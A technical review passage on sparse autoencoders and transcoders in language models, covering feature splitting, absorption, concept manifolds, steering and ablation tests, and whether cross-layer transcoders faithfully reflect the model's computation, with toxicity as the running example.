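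In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) compare the last two possibilities. They built artificial data from known manifolds in a 128-dimensional space and trained SAEs with 512 features. With about four active features per input, a small fixed group of features spanned each manifold and fired together. With fewer active features, the manifold broke up across unrelated groups, and with more, many redundant features fired at each point. SAEs for real language models mixed the shared-subspace and tiling solutions, a mixture that Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

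Decoder vectors alone can't distinguish these cases. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have identical decoder vectors and never fire together, or perpendicular ones and always fire together. In their idealised example, a feature splits into four equally strong parts that share its decoder vector but fire on different texts. Each part has a decoder cosine of 1 with the original, but the cosine between its activations and the original's, taken over many tokens, is only √¼ = 0.5. The two measures often agree in practice. Leask and colleagues compared two of their GPT-2 SAEs and found that the measures were closely related when the decoder cosine was above 0.5.

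Data on which features fire together are more informative.

| Explanation | Expected pattern on toxic tokens |
|---|---|
| Distinct subconcepts | Features fire together when their subconcepts do, as in a threat that contains a slur |
| Corners of a shared subspace | Most of the group fires at once, in varying proportions |
| Tiles on a manifold | One feature or a few neighbours fire, and distant ones never fire together |

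Features for mutually exclusive subconcepts, such as uppercase and lowercase, would also never fire together. Features that tile a concept should overlap only with their neighbors, in a consistent order. For example, a feature for mild insults should sometimes fire with one for moderate insults, and the moderate one with one for severe insults, but the mild and severe features should not fire together.

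The comparison has to be among toxic tokens, because all five features are off on most other text and would look positively correlated for that reason alone. Bhalla and colleagues use a more general method, the Ising model from physics. In one common form, it gives each pattern of active features the probability

P(s) ∝ exp(sum of hᵢsᵢ + sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

where sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, hᵢ sets how often it fires, and the second sum is over pairs. A positive coupling Jᵢⱼ means that two features fire together more often than the rest of the model would predict. In the artificial data, blocks of strong couplings matched the true manifolds. Features that jointly span a manifold have positive couplings, tiles have negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture. Bhalla and colleagues warn that the method is unreliable on real SAEs, where many features respond to more than one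 thing.

Absorption also produces a negative coupling, since the general feature turns off when the narrow one fires, so a negative coupling isn't proof of a manifold. The number of features also doesn't show how many kinds of toxicity the model distinguishes. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that SAEs trained on a simple circle could slightly lower their loss by tiling it with more features. A larger dictionary might therefore use its extra features to tile a manifold more finely instead of representing rarer concepts.

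Bhalla and colleagues offer steering as further evidence for manifolds in real models. Moving an activation from the Wednesday average towards the Thursday average changed the model's output probabilities smoothly. But a network's output usually changes smoothly with its activations, so this would also happen if the days were separate states, which is what Gupta and colleagues concluded from their tests of the weekday ring.

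### Do transcoders split and absorb?

The results so far come from SAEs, but the argument about the sparsity penalty also applies to transcoders, with the MLP's output in place of the activation vector. If an MLP outputs (1, 0) for the general concept and (1, 1) when both concepts are present, merging reduces the penalty by just as much. The reduction can be larger in a CLT, because its tanh penalty barely depends on how strongly a clearly active feature fires. Replacing two such features with one cuts the tanh penalty by about half, compared with 29% for a penalty on the plain sum of activations.

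A CLT also allows absorption between layers. An early feature for "idiot" could write the toxicity direction to every later layer, leaving nothing for a general toxicity feature in layer 10 to add on that word. But a transcoder needs to write a direction only where an MLP does, whereas an SAE on the residual stream has to represent a word's first letter wherever the stream contains it, even if the information came from the embedding. Transcoders could therefore show more absorption than SAEs for some concepts and less for others.

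Shabalin and Piotrowski write that splitting and absorption do not appear in their transcoders by default, although some changes to training can cause them. They make this claim in passing, and their main text gives no absorption rate or first-letter test to support it. In one large set of their transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, MLP neurons with at least one closely matching feature typically had two, and the average was 2.5. This looks like splitting at first sight.

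Most of this has a simpler explanation than feature splitting. Neurons in these models can have positive or negative activations, which often mean different things, and a transcoder feature can't be negative, so it takes two features to represent one neuron. Only the occasional extra copy beyond these two suggests splitting. The result is also weak evidence about concepts such as toxicity, which may not correspond to any one neuron.

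There seems to be no published measurement of splitting or absorption in CLTs. The three "digital" features in the "National Digital Analytics Group" graph suggest splitting, as does the Goodfire feature that worked only for a narrow range of starting years, but neither example comes from a comparison of dictionaries of different sizes. The first-letter test would be a good first measurement, because open CLTs exist for Gemma-2-2B, the model used for most of the SAE results.

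### Choosing a group of features

A single feature is enough to match the concept of toxicity if it fires on nearly all toxic texts and few clean ones. If it misses a recognisable part of the concept, such as threats, and another feature covers that part, the two together are a better match. A k-sparse probe can be used to decide whether to extend the group further, with a feature added only if it raises F1 on new texts by more than a fixed amount, such as 0.03.

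This rule will usually leave out absorbing features, because a feature for one word adds too little to F1. To find them, a researcher can collect the toxic texts that the probe detects but the group misses, and check which features contribute to the toxicity direction in those texts. Chanin and colleagues suggest a version of their test that does this without ablation. It divides a feature's contribution along the probe direction by the activation's total projection onto that direction, and counts the feature as absorbing if the result exceeds a threshold.

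In a CLT, a feature's share of the concept score is its projection contribution divided by that score. If a text containing "idiot" scores 12, its clean version scores 4, and the "idiot" feature contributes 5 to the first and nothing to the second, that feature accounts for 5 of the 8 points of difference. The calculation works at layer 22, where Palit and colleagues measured toxicity in Gemma-2-2B. It also allows for several features each contributing part of the difference.

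Larger groups match almost any direction better. If k features each have cosine c with the concept direction, and the rest of each one points in an unrelated direction, the sum of their decoder vectors has a cosine of

kc / √(k + k(k − 1)c²)

The features for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles each have a cosine of 0.71 with the "blue" direction. Their sum has a cosine of 0.87 with it, because the shapes partly average out. If 70 absorbing features each have a cosine of 0.12 with the concept direction, their sum has a cosine of 0.71 with it.

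Chance matches add up in the same way. In a random dictionary the size of a CLT for Gemma-2-2B, the 50 features that best match any given direction have an average cosine of about 0.08 with it, and their sum has a cosine of about 0.50. A group of 50 toxicity features with a cosine of 0.50 would therefore be no better than chance. Each run of the shuffled baseline for a group should repeat the whole selection and record the score of the best group of the same size.

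The group also has to be tested on different texts from those used to choose it. The confidence intervals that Suvorikova and colleagues derive for comparing groups of features between dictionaries hold only if the researcher fixes the groups beforehand or chooses them on separate data. For toxicity, a researcher could estimate the direction on one set of texts, choose the features on a second, and measure precision and recall on a third.

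Splitting the texts at random may not be strict enough, because the same insults will appear in all three sets. A group with one feature per insult would then score well even though it detects only those particular words. Keeping some insults out of the first two sets shows whether the group also detects insults that weren't used to choose it.

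## Whether a matched feature acts as the concept

A feature can match the toxicity direction and fire on new toxic texts without affecting the model's output in the way its label suggests. Before treating it as the model's unit for toxicity, a researcher can put it through four tests:

- coverage: it fires on nearly all toxic texts
- selectivity: it stays silent on other texts
- ablation: switching it off removes the effects that toxicity has on the output
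- steering: raising it produces those effects on texts without toxicity

Coverage is recall and selectivity is precision. Both can be measured with only labelled texts, while ablation and steering require intervening on the model. The effects of these interventions should appear in the text the model writes, not only in the concept score, because ablating features chosen for their influence on that score will almost always change it.

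Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a feature that is selective but steers poorly. It comes from an SAE at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, and 82% of its strongest activations are on "primary" or closely related tokens. When they amplified it moderately, the model continued a sentence with a teacher and never used "primary". When they amplified it a lot, the model mostly repeated "school", as if it had just read "primary".

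By contrast, a feature in layer 22 had none of its strongest activations on "hair", but raising it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. A feature that makes the model write "hair" has to fire just before the word, so its activations can be expected to fall on other tokens.

A toxicity detector early in the model might behave like the "primary" feature. Raising it could make the model respond as if it had read an insult, perhaps by apologizing, instead of writing an insult. A researcher therefore has to decide before running the steering test which effect would count as success.

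### A near-perfect match that never fires

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) applied ablation and steering to a toy model in which the true concepts were known. The model compresses 32 artificial concepts into eight numbers and then reconstructs them. It learned to represent 22 of the concepts well. Bal trained two SAEs on the eight numbers, each with 128 features. One had four features active at a time, and the other had 13. Bal matched each concept to the feature whose decoder vector had the largest cosine similarity with it, ignoring the sign, and counted the concept as recovered if the cosine was at least 0.90.

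Bal tested a match by presenting one concept alone, switching off the matched feature and measuring how the model's outputs changed. Ablation specificity is the drop in that concept's output divided by the average change in the other outputs. If the concept's output falls by 0.5 and the others change by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 100. Steering specificity is the same kind of ratio, measured by forcing the feature on when the concept is absent.

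| | 4 active features | 13 active features |
|---|---|---|
| Median ablation specificity | 168.8 | 0 |
| Median steering specificity | 149.9 | 21.4 |
| Matched features that never fired on their concept | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |

The abstract presents the 17 of 22 (77%) as features that had passed the 0.90 cut-off. But Bal names only one of the 17 that passed, with a cosine of 0.92, so most of them were probably poor matches that the cut-off would have excluded.

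When Bal retrained both SAEs with a deterministic program, the one with 13 active features recovered 18 of the 22 concepts, but three of the matched features never fired. The same design had recovered only about 11% of the concepts in three earlier training runs, so its failure rates are not very informative.

In the new run, the SAE with four active features again recovered all 22 concepts, and two of the matched features again never fired for their concepts, although their cosines were 0.9997 and 0.9998. The toy model had placed some pairs of concepts on the same line, pointing in opposite directions. For one pair, the same SAE feature was the closest match for both concepts. It fired whenever one of them was present but never for the other, because an activation can't be negative. Ablating it therefore had no effect on the other concept.

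A sign error in Bal's original steering code at first hid part of this result. The matching ignored signs, so the code always pushed the matched feature in the positive direction. In a check on a feature that pointed away from its concept, this pushed the concept's output below zero, the final ReLU set it to zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0. With the sign corrected, pushing the shared feature to a negative value raised the other concept with a specificity of 310. All five such pairs in the two SAEs behaved this way, with steering specificities of 143 to 310 and ablation effects of zero.

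Bal concludes that a feature can be useless for monitoring a concept but effective for steering it. However, the SAE cannot give a feature a negative activation, so the steering result shows only that the line through the decoder vector affects the model, not that the feature represents both concepts. For toxicity, keeping the sign of the cosine avoids this mistake. Checking whether a feature fires on toxic texts takes one pass through the data, so it makes sense to do this before any ablation.

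Bal also tried the audit on an SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight texts for and eight against each. Only seven concepts had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven features never fired. The median ablation specificity was 1.63, so switching off a matched feature affected its own concept little more than the others. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Eight texts per side give a noisy direction, which could explain both this overlap and why so few concepts had a match.

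### Steering at several strengths

Steering at a single strength can mislead. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered features in both directions and at several strengths. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B fires most strongly on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They added multiples of its decoder vector to the residual stream while the model answered questions about itself, and counted the answers that contained a disclaimer.

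| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Raising the feature made disclaimers rarer, which would not be expected if the feature controlled them. At +500, the model instead wrote about being "deep in contemplation and introspection". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the texts on which the feature is normally active but doesn't fully describe what the feature controls.

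Most of those contemplative answers were barely coherent. Only 12 of 96 avoided repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual check, which looks for very short outputs and for the same word or character many times in a row, flagged none of them.

Suppressing a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B produced more fluent text, and almost all the answers remained coherent. It lowered the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. Fewer disclaimers are what we would expect if the feature's label were correct, so only the "we" voice is evidence against the label.

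The mismatch may not be common. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 highest-ranked features in Qwen and found no other case in which steering led to a different, coherent style. They attribute this to Qwen's text becoming incoherent at the steering strengths needed to change its style, so the screen doesn't show that the other labels are right.

Suppressing one philosophy-of-mind feature reduced the variety of words to about 65% of its normal level. Steering along 50 random directions reduced it to about the same level, with a push that changed the length and angle of the stream vectors about as much as suppressing the feature did. Someone who tested only the feature might have attributed the loss to the concept, when any push of the same size would have caused it.

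### SAE features against the difference of means

Even a feature that passes all four tests may be less useful than the concept direction a researcher already has. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with concept directions in two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, the researchers took 500 concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE features, so every concept came with a feature that was supposed to represent it. A language model then wrote training and test texts for each concept. Some test texts without the concept used a related word in another sense, which makes false alarms more likely.

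Detection was measured by AUC. For steering, a language model gave each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
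|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen by its AUC on the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature with the concept as its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference of means did better than either kind of SAE feature at both detection and steering. Choosing the feature by its AUC brought its detection score close to that of the difference of means but didn't improve steering. The linear probe had the same gap between the two tasks, with one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores.

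A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.914, so a method could do well at detection by responding to vocabulary. Wu and colleagues also say that the automatic descriptions tend to focus on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Some features that scored badly may therefore represent something other than the concept described.

AUC can also make a detector look more selective than it would be in ordinary text, where most concepts are rare. Wu and colleagues added texts without the concept until the share containing it fell from half to about 1%. The F1 of the described SAE features at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B then dropped from 0.77 to 0.28, while the F1 of the difference of means dropped from 0.92 to 0.71.

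### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues reply that SAE features do better on this benchmark if researchers choose them by their effects. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its decoder vector promotes most when read directly as a prediction. They raise the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how likely the model then is to produce the top-ranked of those tokens. This gives the feature's output score and takes only one run of the model.

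In Gemma-2-2B and 9B, features with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the layers. Features in the first half mostly had low output scores but often fired on the tokens they promote, like the "primary" feature. A few features had high output scores and also fired on the tokens they promote, but steering with them tended to produce associated words. For example, raising a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

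On the benchmark, Arad and colleagues steered with the SAE features for the two layers of Gemma-2-9B. They averaged the benchmark scores twice, once with a cut-off on the output score and once without.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no cut-off | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
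| Difference of means, Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it did not come from choosing features. At layer 31, the score rose by 0.330, and 0.247 of that rise appeared without a cut-off. They suggest that this difference comes from the instructions they sampled or from an unstable judge. Either could also have raised the score for the difference of means, but they compare against its published score.

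The cut-off also removes concepts from the average, so the filtered SAE score covers only concepts whose feature steers well, while the score for the difference of means covers all 500. A much lower cut-off of 0.01 excluded about 60% of a separate random sample of features. The experiment shows that one run of the model can identify many features that will steer badly, but not that every concept has a good steering feature. Someone whose best match for toxicity has a low output score would still have to find another feature.

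Later results on other tasks suggest that larger groups of features can steer better than the difference of means. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tests groups of 100 to 1,500 SAE features. In Gemma-2-2B, the groups beat the difference of means at changing sentiment and reducing toxicity, but not at settling conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory. Adding features whose decoder vectors were similar to those of the top-ranked features raised success rates by up to about four percentage points.

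The same experiments show that a feature's rank is an imperfect guide to its steering effect. Some groups of the 50 top-ranked features plus 50 drawn at random from the next 100 steered better than the top 100. All these groups are too large to support a claim about any single feature.

### Groups of features that fire together

Deng, Hu and colleagues compared groups of features with single features in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran prompts such as "The capital city of China is" through Gemma-2-2B with an SAE at every layer and kept the five most active features at each token. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations over the prompt correlated above 0.9, and dropped any feature active on more than 1% of ordinary tokens. Each set of linked features became a candidate group.

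Ablating the group for China in that prompt changed the most likely answer from Beijing (97% probability) to Madrid (39%), followed by Warsaw, Rome and Paris. The top answers were still capitals, but of other countries, as one would expect if the group represented China and nothing else in the question.

Deng and colleagues then ablated one group of features and raised another, for example to replace China with Nigeria. They counted a success when the model gave the answer for the new country. For comparison, they did the same with single features, choosing the feature whose ablation changed the output most for each country or type of fact.

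| Change | Groups | Single features |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 96% | 83% |
| Type of fact (capital, currency or language) | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

A single feature was therefore enough most of the time, at least for ten well-known countries. Steering with groups of features worked much less well on transformations of verbs, such as giving the past tense or a synonym. It succeeded 48% of the time at changing the verb and 23% at changing the transformation. Ablating the verb groups also lowered accuracy on country facts to 73% and on translation to 64%, while ablating the country groups left accuracy on the other two tasks at 93% or higher. Deng and colleagues chose the groups by hand, partly for their effects on the output, so some success was likely, but they tested steering on prompts in a different format.

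The method worked far less well with per-layer transcoders than with SAEs. Deng and colleagues looked for groups of features representing French, German and Spanish in translation prompts. Ablating the most active features had little effect on the outputs, and for some prompts, ablating essentially all of them did not change the answer. They found groups that affected the output for only 7 of the 11 words they had used with SAEs. When they ablated the group for one language and raised the group for another, the model translated into the new language 27% of the time, compared with 98% for SAE groups.

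The two figures come from somewhat different procedures. For the transcoders, Deng and colleagues lowered the correlation cut-off to 0.7 and kept features active on many ordinary tokens, which produced large, overlapping groups. They attribute the poor results at least partly to information in the transcoders' error terms.

Where the dictionary sits in the model probably matters too. Their SAEs read the residual stream, so ablating an SAE feature can remove a concept wherever it came from. Ablating transcoder features removes only what an MLP wrote, so the word "French" stays in the stream if it came from the embedding or attention copied it from an earlier token.

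### When ablation changes nothing

A failed ablation may mean that the feature is unrelated to the concept, or that the model has another way to do the same job. The feature may also have already been off on those texts, for instance because of absorption. The check for whether it fires would show if it was off.

To tell whether a feature is redundant or has no effect, a researcher has to ablate its possible substitutes as well. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the combined activation of features A and B exceeds 0.5, and each has activation 1 on a toxic request. Either feature alone can trigger a refusal. In a second model, A fires on the same requests but has no effect, and B alone triggers the refusal. Ablating only A leaves the refusals in place in both models, while ablating only B stops them in the second model but not the first.

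| Ablated | A and B are redundant | Only B has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | Refuses | Refuses |
| B | Refuses | Complies |
| A and B | Complies | Complies |

Ablating A alone gives the same result in both models, and so does ablating A and B together. Only the comparison between ablating B alone and ablating both shows whether A matters. If the model already complies when B alone is ablated, A has nothing left to contribute, but if it complies only when both are ablated, A was acting as a backup.

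The experiment depends on finding B, which may be a group of features. If ablating every candidate changes nothing, a researcher can remove the concept direction by subtracting each residual stream vector's projection onto it. A change in the output then suggests that the features missed something, such as information in the error terms. If the output still doesn't change, the behaviour probably doesn't depend on that direction.

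Ablating many features can also break the model in ways unrelated to the concept, so the experiment needs a control group of similar features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen included such a group when they suppressed three Qwen features together, for philosophy of mind, disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at strength −500 left recipes and instructions intact, but when they suppressed all three, the model kept the layout of a recipe and filled it with placeholders such as "Vc. 100+".

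Suppressing the original three features produced placeholders in seven of 72 texts. Suppressing five other sets of three features with nearly the same combined length produced none in 360 texts, and using random directions of matched size produced them in six of 2,400. The five other sets caused more looping or otherwise broken text than the original three did, but the placeholders seem specific to the original three.

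Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen take the result to mean that each feature can compensate for the loss of another. This interpretation is less certain, because suppressing three features at −500 pushes the residual stream almost twice as far as suppressing one. When they suppressed the philosophy feature alone at −1000, which pushes the stream about as far as suppressing all three at −500, placeholders appeared in one of 90 texts. The rate was higher with all three suppressed, at seven of 72, but the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

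The method also subtracts a fixed vector at every token, even where the feature is already off. This could make the model's recipes worse even if the model never uses these features to write them. Setting the features' activations to zero, separately and together, would test redundancy better.

### What may not transfer to cross-layer transcoders

All these results except the per-layer transcoder experiment come from SAEs, mostly on the residual stream. Like a per-layer transcoder, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) misses information that comes from the embedding or attention. But part of the advantage of groups over single features may come from including copies of one concept at many layers, which a CLT can merge. A single CLT feature might therefore pass tests that a single SAE feature fails.

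Tests designed for a single decoder vector also need adjusting for CLT features. An output score should use the sum of the feature's decoder vectors over all the layers it writes to. A random control for steering should match the lengths of those vectors and the angles between them, for example by applying the same random rotation to all of them.

The hardest choice in ablating a feature is how the rest of the model should respond. Suppose a CLT feature adds 1 to the toxicity score at layer 3 and another 1 at layer 4. In the original model, the layer 4 MLP adds its 1 only in response to the layer 3 output. If a researcher subtracts 1 at layer 3 while the real MLPs keep running, the layer 4 MLP therefore adds nothing, and the score falls from 2 to 0, as it should. Subtracting the feature's layer 4 contribution as well takes the score to −1.

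Holding each MLP's output at its original value before subtracting the feature's contributions gives the right answer of 0. But it prevents later MLPs from compensating for the missing feature, so the ablation can make a feature look necessary when the model has a backup. Letting the MLPs run and subtracting only the layer 3 contribution would avoid both problems in this example, but only because the researcher knows that the layer 4 contribution depends entirely on the layer 3 one.

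## Whether the features reflect the model's own computation

A transcoder is mechanistically faithful if it computes an MLP's output by the same steps as the MLP. It can match the output without being faithful, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different methods. A feature that passes every test for toxicity may therefore belong to a transcoder that misdescribes how the model recognises toxic text.

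Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that this problem arose with the move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE only describes what an activation vector contains, while a transcoder feature also implies a causal link between what it reads and what it writes. Good reconstruction doesn't confirm that link, because researchers measure reconstruction on texts like those in the training data. Two different mechanisms can give the same outputs on those texts and still give different outputs on others.

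### A feature for one repeated input

Olah's toy model is the absolute-value function, applied to each entry of a vector:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A faithful transcoder has two features for each entry, one for positive values and one for negative values. Olah trained transcoders on random inputs, in which each entry was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1, and the transcoders learned almost exactly this solution.

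For the next transcoder, about 5% of the training inputs were one fixed vector, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature that fires on p and outputs p. The absolute-value function has no special case for p, so this feature reflects the training data rather than the function's computation.

The feature is useful because it increases sparsity. Suppose its activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and its decoder vector is p. On input p, the activation is 1 and the output is exactly right, with one active feature instead of three. The ordinary features for the first three entries shifted so that they stayed off on p, much as a general feature does in absorption.

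At p, both solutions have zero error. If the first entry drops to 0.9, the true output is (0.9, 1, 1) in those three places. The special feature's activation also drops to 0.9, so the feature writes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

Olah found that the strength of this memorisation depended on the product of how often p appeared and how heavily training penalised active features. Both conditions hold for real transcoders, because web text contains many repeated passages, such as licences and disclaimers. A feature for such a passage is faithful if the language model memorised the passage too, but we can't tell from the feature alone whether it did. A widely copied abusive post could produce a feature that closely matches a toxicity direction, even if the model processes the post like any other abuse.

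### Comparing derivatives

The two solutions differ at p in how their outputs respond to small changes. The Jacobian records this. It is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the change in output i per unit change in input j. For the first three entries at p, the two Jacobians are

absolute-value function: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

special feature: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

Each output of the function depends only on its own input, while each output of the transcoder depends on all three inputs. The cosine similarity between the two matrices, each treated as a list of nine numbers, is 3 / (√3 × 3), or 0.58, even though the outputs agree perfectly.

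Olah therefore proposes adding a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

|J(MLP) − J(transcoder)|²

Calculating the full matrices J(MLP) and J(transcoder) at every training step would take too much compute. Multiplying both by a random vector v and penalising |J(MLP)v − J(transcoder)v|² takes much less, and gives the same result on average, up to a constant. In the toy model, this penalty removed the special feature, though some ordinary features ended up slightly off their ideal directions.

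A transcoder might misleadingly match the model's Jacobian by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which affect the derivatives while barely activating. Superposition also means that a perfect match isn't the goal. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong component for the concept and nine weak ones for the rest. A good transcoder should match the strong component and could reasonably ignore the weak ones. Olah presents all this as preliminary work, with low confidence.

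### Why a cross-layer transcoder may skip steps

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has to match every MLP's output, as per-layer transcoders do, but features from much earlier layers can supply it. Some interpretability researchers argue that CLT training rewards the use of this freedom to skip intermediate steps. Their argument has three premises:

- A large enough set of early features can approximate a computation that takes the model several steps.
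- Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the sparsity penalty, while activating another feature adds a lot.
- Nothing in the loss rewards a dictionary for keeping the middle step.

The second premise follows from the tanh penalty, which barely rises when a clearly active feature gains another decoder vector. As in the earlier example, one feature that writes to two layers can incur half the penalty of two separate features.

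A small Boolean model makes the argument concrete. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and two MLP layers:

first layer: u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1), u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 1), u₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄ − 1), u₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃ − 1)

second layer: z = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ − 1)

The first layer checks whether x₁ differs from x₂ and whether x₃ differs from x₄. The second sets z to 1 only if both pairs differ.

A dictionary can avoid the second step by giving each input its own feature. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − 3) is 1 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 on the other fifteen inputs. In a CLT, this feature can write u₁ and u₃ to the first layer's output and z to the second layer's. The table compares how many features are active when the dictionary follows the model's steps and when it uses such a lookup table.

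| Inputs | Number | Model's own steps | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One pair differs | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Per-layer transcoders could use the same table in the first layer, but they would still need a second-layer feature to write z.

When researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on this model, it reproduced both layers perfectly with eight first-layer features and never activated a second-layer feature. Four of the eight fired on the four inputs that make z equal 1. Per-layer transcoders did use a second-layer feature, which took the intermediate results as input, as the model does.

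The two accounts give different results if someone erases u₁ to u₄ before the second layer reads them. The model's z is then always 0, but the CLT's graph predicts no change because it has no link from the intermediate results to z.

A shortcut can matter even if it predicts correctly on new inputs, because correct predictions don't prove that it is faithful to the model's computation. Repeated addition and long multiplication, for example, give the same products for all whole numbers by different steps. The lookup table also fails on new inputs. On (2, −1, 0, 0), which is not one of the original sixteen, the model computes u₁ = 2 and z = 1, while every feature in the table stays at zero.

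Sixteen inputs are also much easier to tabulate than ordinary language. In a real model, a table of whole inputs would need far too many features, so a CLT might have to keep the intermediate ones.

### Evidence from real models

CLTs for real models rely heavily on early layers. A CLT for GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained jointly on the same data had similar numbers in every layer. In an open CLT's graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the positive contributions to the top answer came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions built up steadily with depth.

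This is weak evidence of skipped steps. A CLT that merged repeated copies of a feature, as its designers intended, would also shift activity towards the layer where each feature first appears. The two Gemma dictionaries also came from different training projects, so their activity may be concentrated in different layers for other reasons.

A case study of a memorised text is more directly relevant to the argument. Gemma-2-2B continues the standard MIT software licence with "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer transcoders' graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell", and a second group promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The second group also fired on 11 of 20 unrelated prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing this group changed the model's output from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an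 invented licence.

The CLT's graph contained no counterpart to the verb features. Its features for "sell" connected mostly to first- and second-layer features for particular tokens, which suggests that the model simply memorised the passage. The per-layer graph suggests that the model relied in large part on general grammar.

The CLT may have just missed one feature, though the researchers argue that its loss encourages it to miss middle-layer features. One example can't show how often this happens, and they concede that the CLT may be right here and the per-layer transcoders wrong. The verb features' effect on the invented licence makes that less likely, since the model can't have memorised a text that didn't exist.

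The most direct remedy would be to penalise each decoder vector separately, so that a feature writing to ten layers incurs about the same penalty as ten features. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, summing the decoder lengths in this way did little to even out the number of active features across layers. The low penalty on extra decoder vectors may therefore not be the main reason CLTs favour early layers.

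In Gemma-2-2B, the two features that best predicted Palit and colleagues' toxicity scores were both in the first layer of a CLT. Slurs are easy to recognise from the words alone, so the model may detect them that early. But a CLT that skipped steps in the model's computation would also have its best toxicity features there.

### Testing the graphs by perturbation

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the problem in one of their examples, a prompt about Copenhagen. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT's graph showed none of these interactions. They write that the CLT is unfaithful if the features also reinforce each other in the original model.

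Researchers tested how well the graphs predict the original model's behaviour by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recording how later features changed. The rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and its measured effect was 0.72. Influence over all paths predicted the effect on the model's output better than direct edges or activation strength did.

The figure of 0.72 makes the graphs look somewhat better than they are. The experiment kept attention fixed, so one feature's direct effect on another depended on the first feature's decoder vectors and the second's encoder vector, and the graph computes the edge from those same vectors. Ameisen and colleagues say that such experiments are almost certain to confirm direct links.

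A harder test is to disturb the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and compare how their activations change. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the replacement model's change could be the right size but about 37 degrees off in direction.

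The errors grew over later layers, especially in the size of the predicted change, and larger dictionaries did worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed rescaling factors are the cause. The original model rescales the stream again after a disturbance, which limits how large the change can grow, but the local replacement model keeps the old factors and so lacks this limit. An edge between neighbouring layers is therefore fairly trustworthy, but a path from a first-layer slur feature to a toxicity score at layer 22 needs an ablation in the original model to confirm it.

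Per-layer transcoders predicted the direction of the changes about as well as CLTs. The per-layer transcoders had a smaller error one layer after the disturbance, but in the largest dictionaries their error then grew slightly faster. If CLTs skip many steps, skipping them did not make their predictions clearly worse in this test.

### Features that copy neurons

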